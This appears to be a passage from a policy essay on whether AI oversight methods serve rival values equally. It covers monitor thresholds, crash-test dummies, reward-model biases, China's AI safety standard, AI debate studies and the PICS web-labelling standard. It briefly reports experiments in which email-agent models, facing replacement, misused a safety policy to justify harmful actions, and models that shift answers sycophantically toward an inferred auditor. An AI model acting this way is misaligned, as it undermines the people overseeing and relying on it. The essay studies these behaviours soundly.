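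This helps separate enforcement from values, but only if the scores are accurate as probabilities, so that about 5% of the actions scored at 5% really are harmful. A monitor tuned on data in which one action in 100 was harmful will usually overstate the danger where the true rate is one in 10,000. The vendor or the operator has to correct for this, which is much harder if the monitor returns only a verdict. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard reasons its way to a verdict, so its training partly determines how it balances false alarms against missed harms. A customer can write "when in doubt, allow" into the policy, but what counts as doubt still depends on the model.

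Some of the examples that people label to train a monitor are also borderline, like Douglas's slides. If the labelers mark every doubtful action as harmful, the monitor will learn to give such actions high scores. The vendor could instead record the disagreement, labeling an action 0.6 if six out of ten people call it harmful. This avoids forcing a decision on each example, but the vendor still has to choose the ten people and tell them what "harmful" means.

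### Choosing between two settings

Suppose an AI company's agents take 1,000,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful, and the company can set its monitor's threshold at either of two levels.

| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions caught | 90 | 70 |
| Harmful actions missed | 10 | 30 |
| False-alarm rate | 1% | 0.1% |
| False alarms | 9,999 | about 1,000 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 0.9% | 6.5% |

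Setting A catches 20 more harmful actions than setting B but raises about 9,000 more false alarms, or about 450 for each extra catch. If a company chooses A on these grounds, it is treating one missed harmful action as at least as bad as 450 false alarms, and if it chooses B, it is treating a miss as no worse than that. B raises about 14 false alarms for each harmful action it catches. Anyone who thinks a miss is as bad as between 14 and 450 false alarms should therefore prefer B both to A and to no monitor.

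No fact about the monitor determines the right ratio. The right ratio depends partly on what the harmful actions are, because 20 more spam messages matter much less than 20 more attempts to shut down a hospital's computers. It also depends on what happens after an alarm. If a person spends five minutes checking each alarm, correct or false, setting A requires about 841 hours and setting B about 89. Each additional harmful action caught by setting A takes about 38 more hours of checking, which many companies would consider reasonable for stopping an attack on a hospital but absurd for stopping a spam message.

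Engineers can improve monitors considerably without settling the ratio. A monitor that caught 90 harmful actions with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would catch as many as setting A with far fewer false alarms, and more than setting B with no more false alarms, so neither old setting would be preferable at any ratio. Research that reduces both kinds of error is the best candidate for technical work that people with different values could support. But a new monitor will often catch more harm and also raise more false alarms, and then the choice depends on the ratio again.

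### Who bears the false alarms

The totals and the average false-alarm rate of 1% do not show how the errors are distributed among people. Suppose 20,000 of the million actions belong to security researchers, whose harmless work often looks like hacking. If 6,000 of setting A's false alarms fall on them, the monitor blocks 30% of what they do. The other 3,999 false alarms block about 0.4% of everyone else's harmless actions.

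A company could flag researchers less often by raising the threshold for them, but an attacker might then pretend to be a researcher. It could check their identities, but that would favour researchers with a recognised employer over those who work alone. Or it could keep one threshold for everyone and accept that some useful research will stop. Each option can be defended without any wish to harm researchers, and each distributes the burden differently.

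Whoever chooses the threshold usually bears only some of the harm from either error. A company that expects lawsuits and bad headlines after a missed attack may block too much, since wrongly blocked users seldom sue. A company that fears losing customers to a more permissive rival may block too little if an attack would mostly hurt strangers. Either company may apply the formula correctly to its own losses and still reach a threshold that the public would reject. Publishing the two error rates for each affected group would at least let outsiders work out what trade-off the company had made.

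### Crash-test dummies

Decisions about whom a test represents are harder to notice than a numerical threshold, which somebody can look up and change. Crash testing is an example. According to NHTSA's *Progress with THOR-05F, WorldSID-05F, and Female Crash Safety Research* (2026), a report to Congress by the US road-safety regulator, early dummies centred on a midsize man. Engineers scaled that design up for a large man and down for a small woman. Fortune (2025) dates the standard dummy in the government's five-star ratings to 1978 and describes it as based almost entirely on a man's body.

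Regulators and consumer testers still use a crash-test dummy of the average man to represent the average adult. Its sensors may be perfectly accurate and still reveal little about women. In *Average female and male dummy responses in rear impact tests*, Svensson (2026) put average-sized female and male dummies in two car seats that had protected men and women differently in real crashes. In impacts at 16 km/h, the dummies responded noticeably differently, and results for one sex were an inadequate guide to the other.

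Newer figures from the regulator, NHTSA, show a much smaller gap between women's and men's risk of death in modern cars than writers often cite. Fortune reports that women are 73% more likely than men to be injured in a head-on crash and 17% more likely to die in a car crash. NHTSA traces a figure of 17% to a 2013 study dominated by older vehicles. It estimates that among front-seat occupants in similar crashes, women's risk of death was 18.3% higher than men's in vehicles from model years 1960 to 2009, but 6.3% higher in those from 2010 to 2020 and 2.9% higher in those from 2015 to 2020.

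The difference in injuries is larger. NHTSA's study of crashes from 2000 to 2022 found that women had 46% higher odds of a moderate or worse injury in a frontal crash, and 128% higher odds of one to the foot or ankle. In its press release, the agency calls these differences in "risk", which slightly exaggerates them. If 10% of men were injured in a certain kind of crash, 46% higher odds would mean that about 14% of women were. For most serious injuries in frontal crashes, including those to the head and chest, the difference between the sexes was not statistically significant.

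These figures do not show how much of the gap the male dummy caused. Women's bodies may be more vulnerable to some injuries in any car, and the gap in deaths narrowed before regulators adopted an advanced female dummy. The Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A shrinking path to safety*, by Shannon Vallor and Ewa Luger, uses the dummies to argue against leaving AI safety to technical experts. Its claim that the resulting cars kill women at "vastly higher rates" is too strong for recent cars, but its point about narrow expertise doesn't depend on that claim, because the engineers' assumption about bodies determined what the test could detect.

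The correction has been slow. The latest US final rule on a female crash-test dummy, *Anthropomorphic Test Devices, HIII 5th Percentile Female Test Dummy* (Federal Register, 2025), only revised an older model of a small woman. It changed the chest jacket and spine box specifications in response to a petition carmakers filed in 2014, and a later notice (Federal Register, 2025) delayed its effective date to 20 March 2025. That November, the government released the design of a more advanced dummy, the THOR-05F, whose shape and responses are based on data on women. The US Department of Transportation said it would consider the dummy for safety ratings and compliance tests after publishing a final rule, and Michigan Public (2025) reported that nobody had yet rewritten the tests to include it.

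NBC News' *Federal government to require car companies to use female crash test dummies* gave 2027 or 2028 as the earliest expected date for using the female dummy in new-car testing. In August 2026, NHTSA proposed delaying its updated crashworthiness ratings by two years, according to PRIA's *NHTSA Axes Old Tests* (2026). That delay could also postpone the dummy's use in ratings.

A defender of neutral testing would be largely right to call the original omission an engineering mistake. Few people would argue openly that women's safety matters less, so a regulator can adopt a better dummy without settling a political dispute. The choice of what to build next is less clearly an engineering matter. The THOR-05F represents a woman at the 5th percentile for size, so about 95% of women are larger, and NHTSA is still studying whether it also needs a dummy of average female size. The agency's injury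 study found that risk rises with age and is often higher for people with a body mass index of 30 or more. Developing a dummy takes many years, and a regulator that can develop only one more must decide whether to protect small women, average women, old people or heavy people first.

AI evaluators face a similar choice when they decide who the typical user is. If they test a chatbot's medical advice only with simulated users who are calm adults, they will not learn how it answers a frightened teenager. They can add teenagers but not every kind of user, and the order in which they add people determines whose problems developers fix first.

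### What alignment researchers assume about values

Developers might be able to postpone more of these judgments than they do now. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined what researchers assume about values. They began with four influential papers on training AI systems from human feedback and found 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them. They sorted these by number of citations, discarded papers that mentioned value alignment only in passing, and kept 94. Two of them read each paper and answered 13 questions about it, such as whether it defined values and whether it specified whose values it meant.

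Smart and colleagues found that 79% of the papers neither defined nor described values, although 90% treated them as measurable. In 82%, people's preferences stood in for their values, while 9% based values on principles. Most (91%) did not identify any particular group whose values an AI should follow. Smart and colleagues also judged that 87% used some form of utility maximisation, in which a system tries to get the highest possible total on a single scale.

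Using preferences in place of values can hide disagreement. In the usual method, the difference between a reward model's scores for two answers represents how likely a person is to prefer one to the other. If 70% of raters prefer the first answer, the model learns a difference of ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85. It learns the same number whether every rater was unsure and leaned slightly towards the first answer, or 70% were certain it was right and 30% were certain it was forbidden. A developer who treats both cases as a mild preference for the first answer has decided, perhaps without noticing, how to handle the minority.

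The study's sample is small, and Smart and colleagues do not claim it is complete. Their starting papers were about learning from preferences, so papers citing them were likely to treat values as preferences too. Preference learning usually works by maximising a learned reward, and Smart and colleagues themselves say that the high figure for utility maximisation is unsurprising. Researchers who started with papers on written rules or formal verification might have found something quite different.

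The coding was also less reliable than the headline percentages suggest. Smart and colleagues report average agreement of about 85% between annotators, but the average is about 70% for the 15 questions with published figures. Two annotators agreed only 51% of the time on whether a paper treated values as fixed or changing. They agreed 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values, which is only modestly better than the roughly 67% expected by chance if each had answered "no" for a random 79% of the papers.

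Two of the study's figures contradict each other. Smart and colleagues write that 29 of the 94 papers gave the number of human raters, but also that 77% of the papers that used human raters did not. If the 29 were the remaining 23%, about 126 papers would have used human raters, more than the whole sample. Many papers may well omit this information, as the study finds, but neither figure is safe to quote alone.

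The better-supported results, on measurability and preferences, show that most of these researchers worked with a particular picture of values, but not that they had to. A paper about making a model follow instructions might leave values undefined because the researchers expect someone else to supply them, as they should under the simple thesis. One 2018 paper in the sample claimed that its approach was "agnostic to the ethical paradigm", provided that people could supply enough feedback. The 2022 paper on how OpenAI trained GPT-3 to follow instructions was more cautious, acknowledging that the procedure had aligned the model with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly the company's own labellers and researchers, and not with human values in general.

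## Whether the same infrastructure serves rival values equally well

OpenAI could have trained GPT-3 on the preferences of different labellers. If its methods were neutral in effect, the model would have followed those preferences just as reliably. Researchers can test this by comparing how reliably models follow opposing sets of rules.

Suppose a developer trains one copy of a chatbot to follow the Cypriot rule about 1915 and another to follow the Turkish rule, and the first complies in 95% of test conversations and the second in 80%. The gap might arise because the training method is worse at instilling rules like the Turkish one. The data might also be uneven, because the developer had fewer Turkish examples or started from a model trained mostly on text that contradicts the Turkish position. Or the Turkish rule might be too vague or contradictory for anyone to follow consistently.

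Only a fault in the method counts directly against the claim that methods are neutral. To find the cause of the 15-point gap, the developer can change one thing at a time. If a clearer version of the Turkish rule raises compliance from 80% to 88%, vague drafting explained 8 of those points. If equal numbers of examples then raise it to 93%, uneven data explained another 5. If the last two points remain whichever model the developer starts from, the developer should suspect the method. A customer has less reason to care about the cause, since vendors usually sell the method and the trained model together.

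### Reward maximisation and moral theories

Gabriel doubted the simple thesis because he suspected that reinforcement learning, as a method, suits utilitarianism better than rights. He also discussed "satisficing" theories, which ask only that people have enough of certain goods, whereas an agent built to maximise would keep pursuing those goods beyond that amount. Kantian theories posed a further problem, because an agent must understand what a reason is before it can ask whether everyone could act on that reason. In 2020, such understanding was well beyond most AI systems.

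Language models trained on written principles have since removed much of this difficulty. They can discuss reasons, and a developer can reward a model for keeping a duty rather than for producing a good outcome. A second model reads each answer and scores whether it kept the duty, so the first model gets the maximum reward only by keeping the duty every time. Training that maximises reward can therefore teach a morality that doesn't maximise anything. The difficulty returns if the developer adds this score to another, such as one for helpfulness.

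Gabriel's worry that trained agents respect fixed limits only approximately has held up better. Developers usually reward a model for good answers while penalising it for moving too far from the base model they started with. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the ideal result of such training:

P_trained(y) = P_base(y) × exp(βr(y)) / Z

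Here P_base(y) is the probability that the base model gives answer y, r(y) is the reward for that answer, β is the strength of the reward relative to the penalty, and Z scales the probabilities so they add up to 1. Z cancels out in the ratio of any two answers' probabilities, so training multiplies the odds between them by exp(β × the difference in reward).

Suppose β times the difference in reward between a permitted answer and a forbidden one is 5. Training then multiplies the odds of the permitted answer by about 148. If the base model gave the forbidden answer 10% of the time, the trained model gives it about 0.07% of the time. A utilitarian could accept that as a small shortfall, but someone who thinks the duty is absolute could not. If the base model gave the forbidden answer 90% of the time, the trained model still gives it 5.7% of the time. The same training therefore works much less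 well for a customer whose rule forbids what the base model usually does.

*MoralReason* (An and Du, 2025) came close to testing Gabriel's argument directly. An and Du used 680 dilemmas on which human annotators had disagreed, each with two possible actions. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, identified which action utilitarianism, duty-based ethics and virtue ethics would each recommend. An and Du then used reinforcement learning to train a small language model to reason and choose according to one of these theories, and tested it on new dilemmas without specifying which theory to apply. On a scale from 0 to 1, its alignment with the chosen theory rose by 0.757 for utilitarianism and 0.450 for duty-based ethics. They gave no headline figure for virtue ethics.

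The difference is in the direction Gabriel predicted, but the scoring may explain part of it. An and Du measured how well the model matched one theory relative to the others, so a theory that often agrees with another cannot score very high, even if the model follows it perfectly. In the test dilemmas, duty favoured the first action 74.7% of the time and virtue 71.5%, compared with 58.5% for utilitarianism, so duty and virtue probably agreed often. An and Du also reduced each theory to a list of approved actions. Their experiment shows that a model can learn to choose what duty recommends, but it does not show whether the model would still follow a duty when breaking it would bring a large benefit.

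### Training one model on rival principles

In *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), two copies of one base model learned different values from the same examples. The researchers trained each copy on documents discussing a different written specification. Both specifications favoured the same cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie, but one gave the reason that they were affordable and the other that they were American. The researchers then trained both copies on identical conversations about cheese. The copy trained on the affordability specification went on to prefer cheaper art, transport and clothes, while the other endorsed more pro-American political opinions.

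The method thus extended either rationale to subjects the examples had not mentioned. But the experiment does not show that rival values would do equally well, because a person can favour both affordability and America, and the researchers tested each copy on different questions. The effect might also fade in a finished product. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the effects of training on documents about misaligned AI tended to disappear after a model was trained to reason, and did not carry over to more realistic tests.

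In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) wrote right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced answers to 200 economics questions, all in dry academic prose, and fine-tuned (further trained) a copy of GPT-4.1 on each set. The right-leaning answers moved the model to the right on most other topics, including criminal justice and the environment, and the left-leaning answers moved it to the left by a similar amount. Fine-tuning seems to have worked about equally well in both directions.

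The training also taught the models things that weren't in the data. When asked about various social groups, the copy trained on right-leaning economics gave extreme answers in 28% of samples, while the original gave none. The researchers also scored responses for extreme content, from 0 to 1, on two sets of prompts, many of which were designed to elicit it.

| Version of GPT-4.1 | Prompts probing hard-right views | Prompts probing hard-left views |
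|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Trained on right-leaning economics | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Trained on left-leaning economics | 0.17 | 0.37 |

Both trained versions became more extreme in both directions. A ministry that trained a chatbot on approved answers about 1915 might therefore also change the chatbot's answers about minorities or the police. Putting a few of the same examples in the original model's instructions shifted it in the same direction, but less. This is a reason to put contested rules in a model's instructions instead of training the model on them.

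Graham and colleagues also found that the balanced economics answers moved the model to the right. Either the original model leaned left or the "balanced" answers leaned right, and the shift alone cannot show which.

### China's safety standard

Chinese regulation provides the best evidence that oversight methods can serve different political systems. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), national standard GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. It applies mainly to generative AI services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Tsinghua University and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft it. The standard lists 31 risks in five categories.

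| Category | Risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violating socialist core values | 8 | Inciting subversion of state power, harming the national image, promoting terrorism or pornography |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender or age |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, disclosing trade secrets |
| Violating other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy |
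| Failing the needs of specific services | 2 | Inaccurate or unhelpful answers in fields such as medicine |

At least 90% of a model's sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks. An appendix of reference methods explains how to check this. The developer builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions, with at least 50 on each of the 17 risks in the first two categories and at least 20 on each of the others. Testers draw at least 1,000 questions for human grading and at least 1,000 for automated grading.

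The developer also builds two banks of at least 500 questions to test refusals. The model should refuse at least 95% of the questions in the first bank and no more than 5% of those in the second. The second bank has to include questions about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a model cannot pass by refusing every political question.

Western laboratories use the same basic tools: question banks, human and automated grading, and separate checks for harmful answers and needless refusals. A regulator elsewhere could check for its own political offences instead of harmful answers and keep most of the other tools.

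Some of the requirements reflect Chinese priorities. Under the standard, developers should keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords, with at least 200 for each risk in the first category but only 100 for each kind of discrimination. The single pass rate also lets a model pass despite doing very badly on one risk. If 50 of the 2,000 questions in a bank cover age discrimination, a model that fails all 50 loses only about 2.5 percentage points and could still pass. The standard's drafters chose these rules, though, and a different regulator could set a pass rate for each risk without changing the method.

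Ying, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models*, tested seven Chinese models on 3,100 questions based on an earlier version of the standard, SAC/TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). Two AI models judged the answers, and people checked a sample. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers when the researchers asked the questions without trying to get around the models' safeguards. It leaves out the fifth category, which would have needed expert judges.

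| Model | Socialist core values | Discrimination | Commercial violations | Other people's rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, in Chinese | 4.5 | 14.1 | 12.4 | 6.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3, in English | 9.9 | 21.1 | 11.2 | 9.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1, in Chinese | 14.8 | 27.3 | 28.0 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1, in English | 59.5 | 54.3 | 69.0 | 66.1 |
| Qwen-Max | 3.8 | 3.9 | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| Hunyuan | 2.0 | 8.4 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
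| Moonshot | 2.5 | 14.3 | 5.6 | 2.9 |
| Doubao | 7.9 | 26.3 | 25.6 | 15.7 |
| QwQ-32B | 21.8 | 36.2 | 25.6 | 22.6 |

Apart from DeepSeek-R1 in English, every model broke the rules on socialist core values less often than the rules on discrimination. Developers can evidently train a model to follow China's political code at least as well as rules that many Western companies share. One of the two judges was GPT-4o, so an American model helped grade compliance with China's rules. The comparison somewhat overstates how well models follow the political code, because the socialist core values category also covers terrorism, violence and pornography, which most Western codes restrict too.

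DeepSeek-R1 gave unsafe answers about core values four times as often in English as in Chinese. The model and the code were the same in both languages, so the most likely explanation is that its developer did less safety training in English. That would be a gap in the training data, which more English examples should narrow.

Chinese tests can also treat one side of an international dispute as the correct answer. *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) includes a multiple-choice question about sovereignty over Ren'ai Reef, which the Philippines also claims. It counts DeepSeek-V3's choice as a mistake and praises an older Qwen model for choosing correctly. A related paper, *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025), uses a benchmark that scores multiple-choice questions by accuracy and riskier questions by rates of refusal, responsible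 answers and harmful answers.

A Philippine examiner could use the same format and scoring with the opposite answer key, but results under the Chinese key alone cannot show whether the procedures would work equally well for the Philippines.

### Rules that conflict or leave gaps

Even a single company's rules can be hard to follow consistently. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) started with 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations. They paired values at random and had AI models write requests in which the two conflicted. In one request, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will cut IT costs by 50%.

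Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered more than 300,000 such requests, and another model scored how strongly each answer favoured each value. Most of the twelve models diverged substantially on more than 70,000 of the requests.

The researchers then had three AI judges decide, by majority vote, whether answers from five OpenAI models followed OpenAI's published specification. In a random sample of 1,000 requests, the judges found that all five answers broke the specification for 1.1% of requests. The figure was 9.7% for requests where the models disagreed most and 0.7% where they disagreed least. Zhang and colleagues reasoned that if five quite different answers all break the rules, the rules are probably at fault. When they read such cases, they found principles that contradicted one another and wording open to several interpretations.

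Five models from one developer could also share a weakness, so failure by all five does not prove that the rules are impossible to follow. But the judges' disagreements support the researchers' explanation, because they show that the rules leave a lot to the reader's interpretation. Each pair of judges agreed on only about 70% of answers. If one judge's objection was enough to fail an answer, the share of high-disagreement requests on which all five models failed rose from 9.7% to 49.4%.

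Different companies' models also filled the gaps differently. Claude models tended to favour ethical responsibility, while Google's Gemini models tended towards emotional depth and the OpenAI and xAI models towards efficiency. So when a customer's rule is vague, the vendor's leanings help determine how the model interprets it. The researchers deliberately wrote hard requests, so their figures overstate how often this happens in ordinary use. They also examined only OpenAI's specification, so their results cannot show whether rival rule sets work equally well.

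Better drafting can help without any change to the training method. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues compared three versions of a specification containing the same five rules. One only stated the rules, one split them into many detailed subrules, and one explained the reasons for them. They trained models on each version with the same method and amount of data. The models then acted as a company's email agent and discovered that the company might replace them.

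When trained on the bare rules, one model misused its safety policy to justify a harmful action 20% of the time, compared with 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. For a second model, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%.

A government that can explain clearly what its law is for may therefore get better enforcement than one that cannot. Some governments may prefer a vague law because people who are unsure where the line is will be more careful.

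### Leanings in reward models

Reward models can acquire a political leaning even when nobody trains them on politics. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained twelve reward models to score true statements above false ones, using three sizes of base model and four collections of facts. They had the models score 13,855 pairs of political statements, each made up of a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic. Eleven of the twelve gave higher average scores to the left-leaning statements, and larger models usually leaned further left.

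The models leaned strongly left on labour unions but preferred right-leaning statements about tax. The researchers had found very little political material in the training data and removed it, so it did not cause the leaning. Differences in wording might explain the result for one of the four collections, but not for the others. The result does not show that the truth leans left, because many political statements express values and an AI model had written the pairs.

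Christian and colleagues have since found that reward models can pick up leanings from the base models they are built on. In 2025 they compared two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same human preferences, but from different base models. When the two scored one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the one built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, and the one built on Meta's Llama scored versions of "Freedom" highest.

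In the 2026 paper, Christian and colleagues examined ten reward models and found the same pattern across word lists compiled by psychologists. Models built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher, while models built on Gemma ranked words about relationships higher. On positively worded questions, the Llama models also ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and the Gemma models did the same for words about care, loyalty and sanctity. The difference was already present in the base models, before preference training.

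The researchers then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, with identical data and settings. In a run with about 77,000 preferences, the gap narrowed only during the first third of training. Across the experiments, it took roughly 100,000 preferences or more to overcome the difference. Even that was not enough for a third family, Alibaba's Qwen, whose reward models favoured relationships more strongly than Gemma's did.

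These results point mainly to the data the base models learned from, though the training method may matter too. Another team's reward models, trained with a method that preserves more of the base model's abilities, still showed a large gap after training on more than 630,000 preferences. Christian and colleagues did not isolate the effect of that method.

A government whose values resemble the base model's may need few training examples, while one with different values may need 100,000 and therefore pay more. The second government could choose a different base model, if a suitable one exists.

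Finished chatbots have leanings as well. In the American survey by Stray and colleagues, the default answers of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama were all more popular with liberals, while Grok's leaning varied by issue. Such measurements may partly reflect who seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that every model it tested moved its answers to the right when the person asking seemed conservative, by 0.060 to 0.092 on the study's scale, but moved them left by only 0.003 to 0.017 when the person seemed to be on the left. One possible reason is that the models already answer as if the person testing them is on the left.

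### Debate between AI systems

Some oversight methods rely on a person's judgment of what an AI system says, so they could work better for people with some beliefs than for people with other beliefs. In one such method, called debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides which is right. Debate is meant to help a judge who knows less than either system find the truth, because each system has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

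Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested AI debate on 34 people who held mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Participants judged whether specific claims about the disease were true, before and after three rounds of argument between two copies of GPT-4o. In other sessions they heard from a single AI adviser, which argued for the correct answer only about half the time. The table gives the percentage of correct judgments.

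| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before single adviser | After single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2 | 71.1 | 63.4 | 55.9 |
| Sceptical | 62.0 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 64.3 |

Debate improved accuracy almost equally for both groups, by 6.9 points for mainstream judges and 7.0 for sceptics. The study's summary instead reports gains of 15.2 and 4.7 points, because it compares accuracy after debate with accuracy after hearing a single adviser. Most of the difference between those two gains arises because the single adviser made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate. The 4.7-point gain for sceptics was not statistically significant.

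After adjusting for other characteristics, Rahman and colleagues estimated that the odds of a correct judgment after debate were 1.10 times as high for one group as for the other, with a plausible range of 0.71 to 1.71. With only 68 people, the study was too small to rule out a moderate difference between the groups.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a larger set of experiments with 507 people and ten little-known scientific topics. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser made no significant difference. AI judges did not benefit consistently. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could have been chance. A government that replaced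 human judges with AI models to save money might therefore lose the benefit of debate.

When several similar AI judges discussed a debate, a minority with the right answer gave in to the majority more often than a minority with the wrong answer did. The reverse was true on more diverse panels.

Both studies measured accuracy against an answer key based on scientific evidence. Debate might also help Cypriot and Turkish officials judge whether a document from 1915 is authentic. But there is no answer key for whether a state should punish people who deny a genocide, so a rise in accuracy cannot show that debate treats the two sides of that question equally.

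## What happened to internet standards meant to be neutral

Designers of shared infrastructure have often tried to stay out of disputes that have no established right answer by letting other people set the rules. Some of the best-documented attempts come from the internet. Engineers in organisations called standards bodies agree on protocols, the formats and procedures that computers use to exchange messages, so that machines from different makers can work together.

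### Labels, raters and filters

In 1995 politicians in several countries proposed restricting what people could publish online, usually to protect children. In the United States, the Communications Decency Act made it a federal crime to put pornography on the internet where children could reach it. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, developed an alternative called the Platform for Internet Content Selection, or PICS.

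In *PICS* (1996), Paul Resnick of AT&T's research laboratory and James Miller of the W3C presented the standard to other computer scientists. They argued that any rule about what people may distribute will be too strict for some audiences and too lax for others, so it would be better to control what each person receives. A parent could then block a page for an eight-year-old and allow it for a fifteen-year-old, and nobody would have to take the page down.

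PICS let different organisations write the labels and the filters. A rating service chose the categories and scales, and the publisher or somebody else labelled each page. Filtering software compared the label with limits that a parent, school or employer had set. One sample label gave a page 3 for language, 2 for sex and 0 for violence. The software would block that page if a parent had set the language limit at 2, but not if the limit was 3.

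A label could come with the page or from a separate "label bureau", so raters did not need the publisher's cooperation. Resnick and Miller suggested that the Simon Wiesenthal Center, a Jewish human rights organisation, could label hate speech whether or not neo-Nazi groups agreed.

PICS fixed only the format of labels. Resnick and Miller compared this to specifying where a label goes on a package and in what font, but not its wording. They called PICS "values-neutral" because it could accommodate any categories and any criteria for applying them. In the terms of Hydra's designers, PICS was the mechanism, and the labels and limits were the policy. PICS also let outcomes differ from place to place, which Clark and colleagues later recommended in their paper on tussles.

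Resnick and Miller promised "access controls without censorship" in the subtitle of their 1996 article, and by censorship they meant limits on what a person may distribute. In *PICS, Censorship, & Intellectual Freedom FAQ*, Resnick (1999) acknowledged that this definition was narrow, and that the distinction between access controls and censorship blurs when a central authority restricts what a whole population can receive. The 1996 article had mentioned governments that might want to block foreign material, and civil liberties campaigners criticised it for doing so.

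Regulators and companies were enthusiastic about PICS. Australia's broadcasting regulator strongly endorsed it in July 1996, according to Electronic Frontiers Australia's *Internet Content Rating and Labelling Systems*. Microsoft added a filter to its browser that could read the labels. Lasica's *Ratings for news sites?* reported that the search companies Yahoo, Lycos and Excite had pledged to ask every site in their directories for a label.

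### Lessig's objection

Shortly before the US Supreme Court struck down the Communications Decency Act in June 1997, the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig warned that PICS might be worse than the law it was meant to replace. In *Tyranny in the Infrastructure* (1997), he called PICS "the devil".

Lessig made his fuller argument a year later in *What Things Regulate Speech* (1998). He accepted that PICS was "horizontally" neutral, meaning neutral among viewpoints, since the Christian right and the atheist left could each publish ratings. But it was also "vertically" neutral, because anyone along the route between publisher and reader could run the filter. A parent could install it on a home computer, and a company, an internet provider or a national government could impose it on everyone whose traffic passed through its network. Lessig thought a design should not be neutral between a reader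 who chooses a filter and a state that imposes one.

Readers might not know that a filter was in use. A search engine, for example, could use PICS labels to drop pages from its results without telling them. Lessig reported that the designers had considered making filters visible to users and decided against it.

Defenders of PICS replied that nobody had to use it. Lessig answered that if enough filters blocked unlabelled pages, publishers would have to label their work or lose their readers. Defenders also pointed out that China could use firewalls to censor the web without PICS. But Lessig was more worried about governments that would censor only if it was cheap. Once one service had rated the web, adapting its ratings for another customer would cost far less than starting again. Taiwan was exploring a state-sponsored PICS filter for all local internet providers, and Lessig doubted that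 it would have pursued the idea if it had needed to rate the web itself.

The lawyer Mike Godwin argued that critics should attack harmful uses of the technology and leave the technology itself alone. In reply, Lessig imagined that manufacturers could cheaply make bullets that bounced off children. People would then be right to blame anyone who kept making ordinary bullets, as well as anyone who shot a child. By the same reasoning, people should hold designers responsible for choosing a general tool when a narrower one would do.

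Lessig's narrower tool was a digital certificate proving that its holder was over 17. Only sites with material that was legally obscene for children would have to ask for it, so the scheme would be hard to extend to, say, criticism of the Chinese government. Lessig admitted that punishing publishers could deter them from lawful speech, and that a court might reject the scheme. He also noted that a certificate could just as well show that its holder was an American citizen, so the same system could be used to filter readers by identity rather than pages by content.

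Lessig called an early version of Resnick's answers to such criticisms "honest and clear" in an email that McCullagh (1997) circulated. Resnick agreed that PICS would lead to more controls overall, since "when the price of something drops, more of it will be consumed", but he expected it to help individuals more than governments. A parent who wants to use a church's ratings in Microsoft's software needs a common format, while a state that blocks a list of banned sites at a national firewall gains little from one because it can buy the whole system from a single supplier.

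Resnick acknowledged that PICS made it easier for a government to require publishers to label their own pages and internet providers to block pages that private raters had labelled. He thought individual controls would replace some central ones, but he could not say how many.

The W3C could have used a licence to forbid censors from using PICS. Resnick explained that this would have undercut the standard's neutrality. It would also have made the W3C decide who deserved to use PICS, which he said it was not competent to do. The W3C later added PICSRules, a common language for filter settings, so that a parent could install a trusted group's settings with one click. Computerworld's *Anti-censorship group Asks W3C to reject PICS addition* reported that a coalition of campaigners opposed PICSRules because repressive governments could use it too. The W3C adopted it as an official recommendation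 anyway.

### What became of PICS

The Platform for Internet Content Selection (PICS) failed because hardly anyone supplied labels. Lasica noted early on that dozens of rating systems were possible, but only two groups had devised systems for publishers to rate themselves. W3C's *Platform for Internet Content Selection (PICS)* told website owners that PICS could stay neutral by endorsing no set of categories, but that they did not have "that luxury". They had to choose a set, and it advised them to pick one that other sites were already using.

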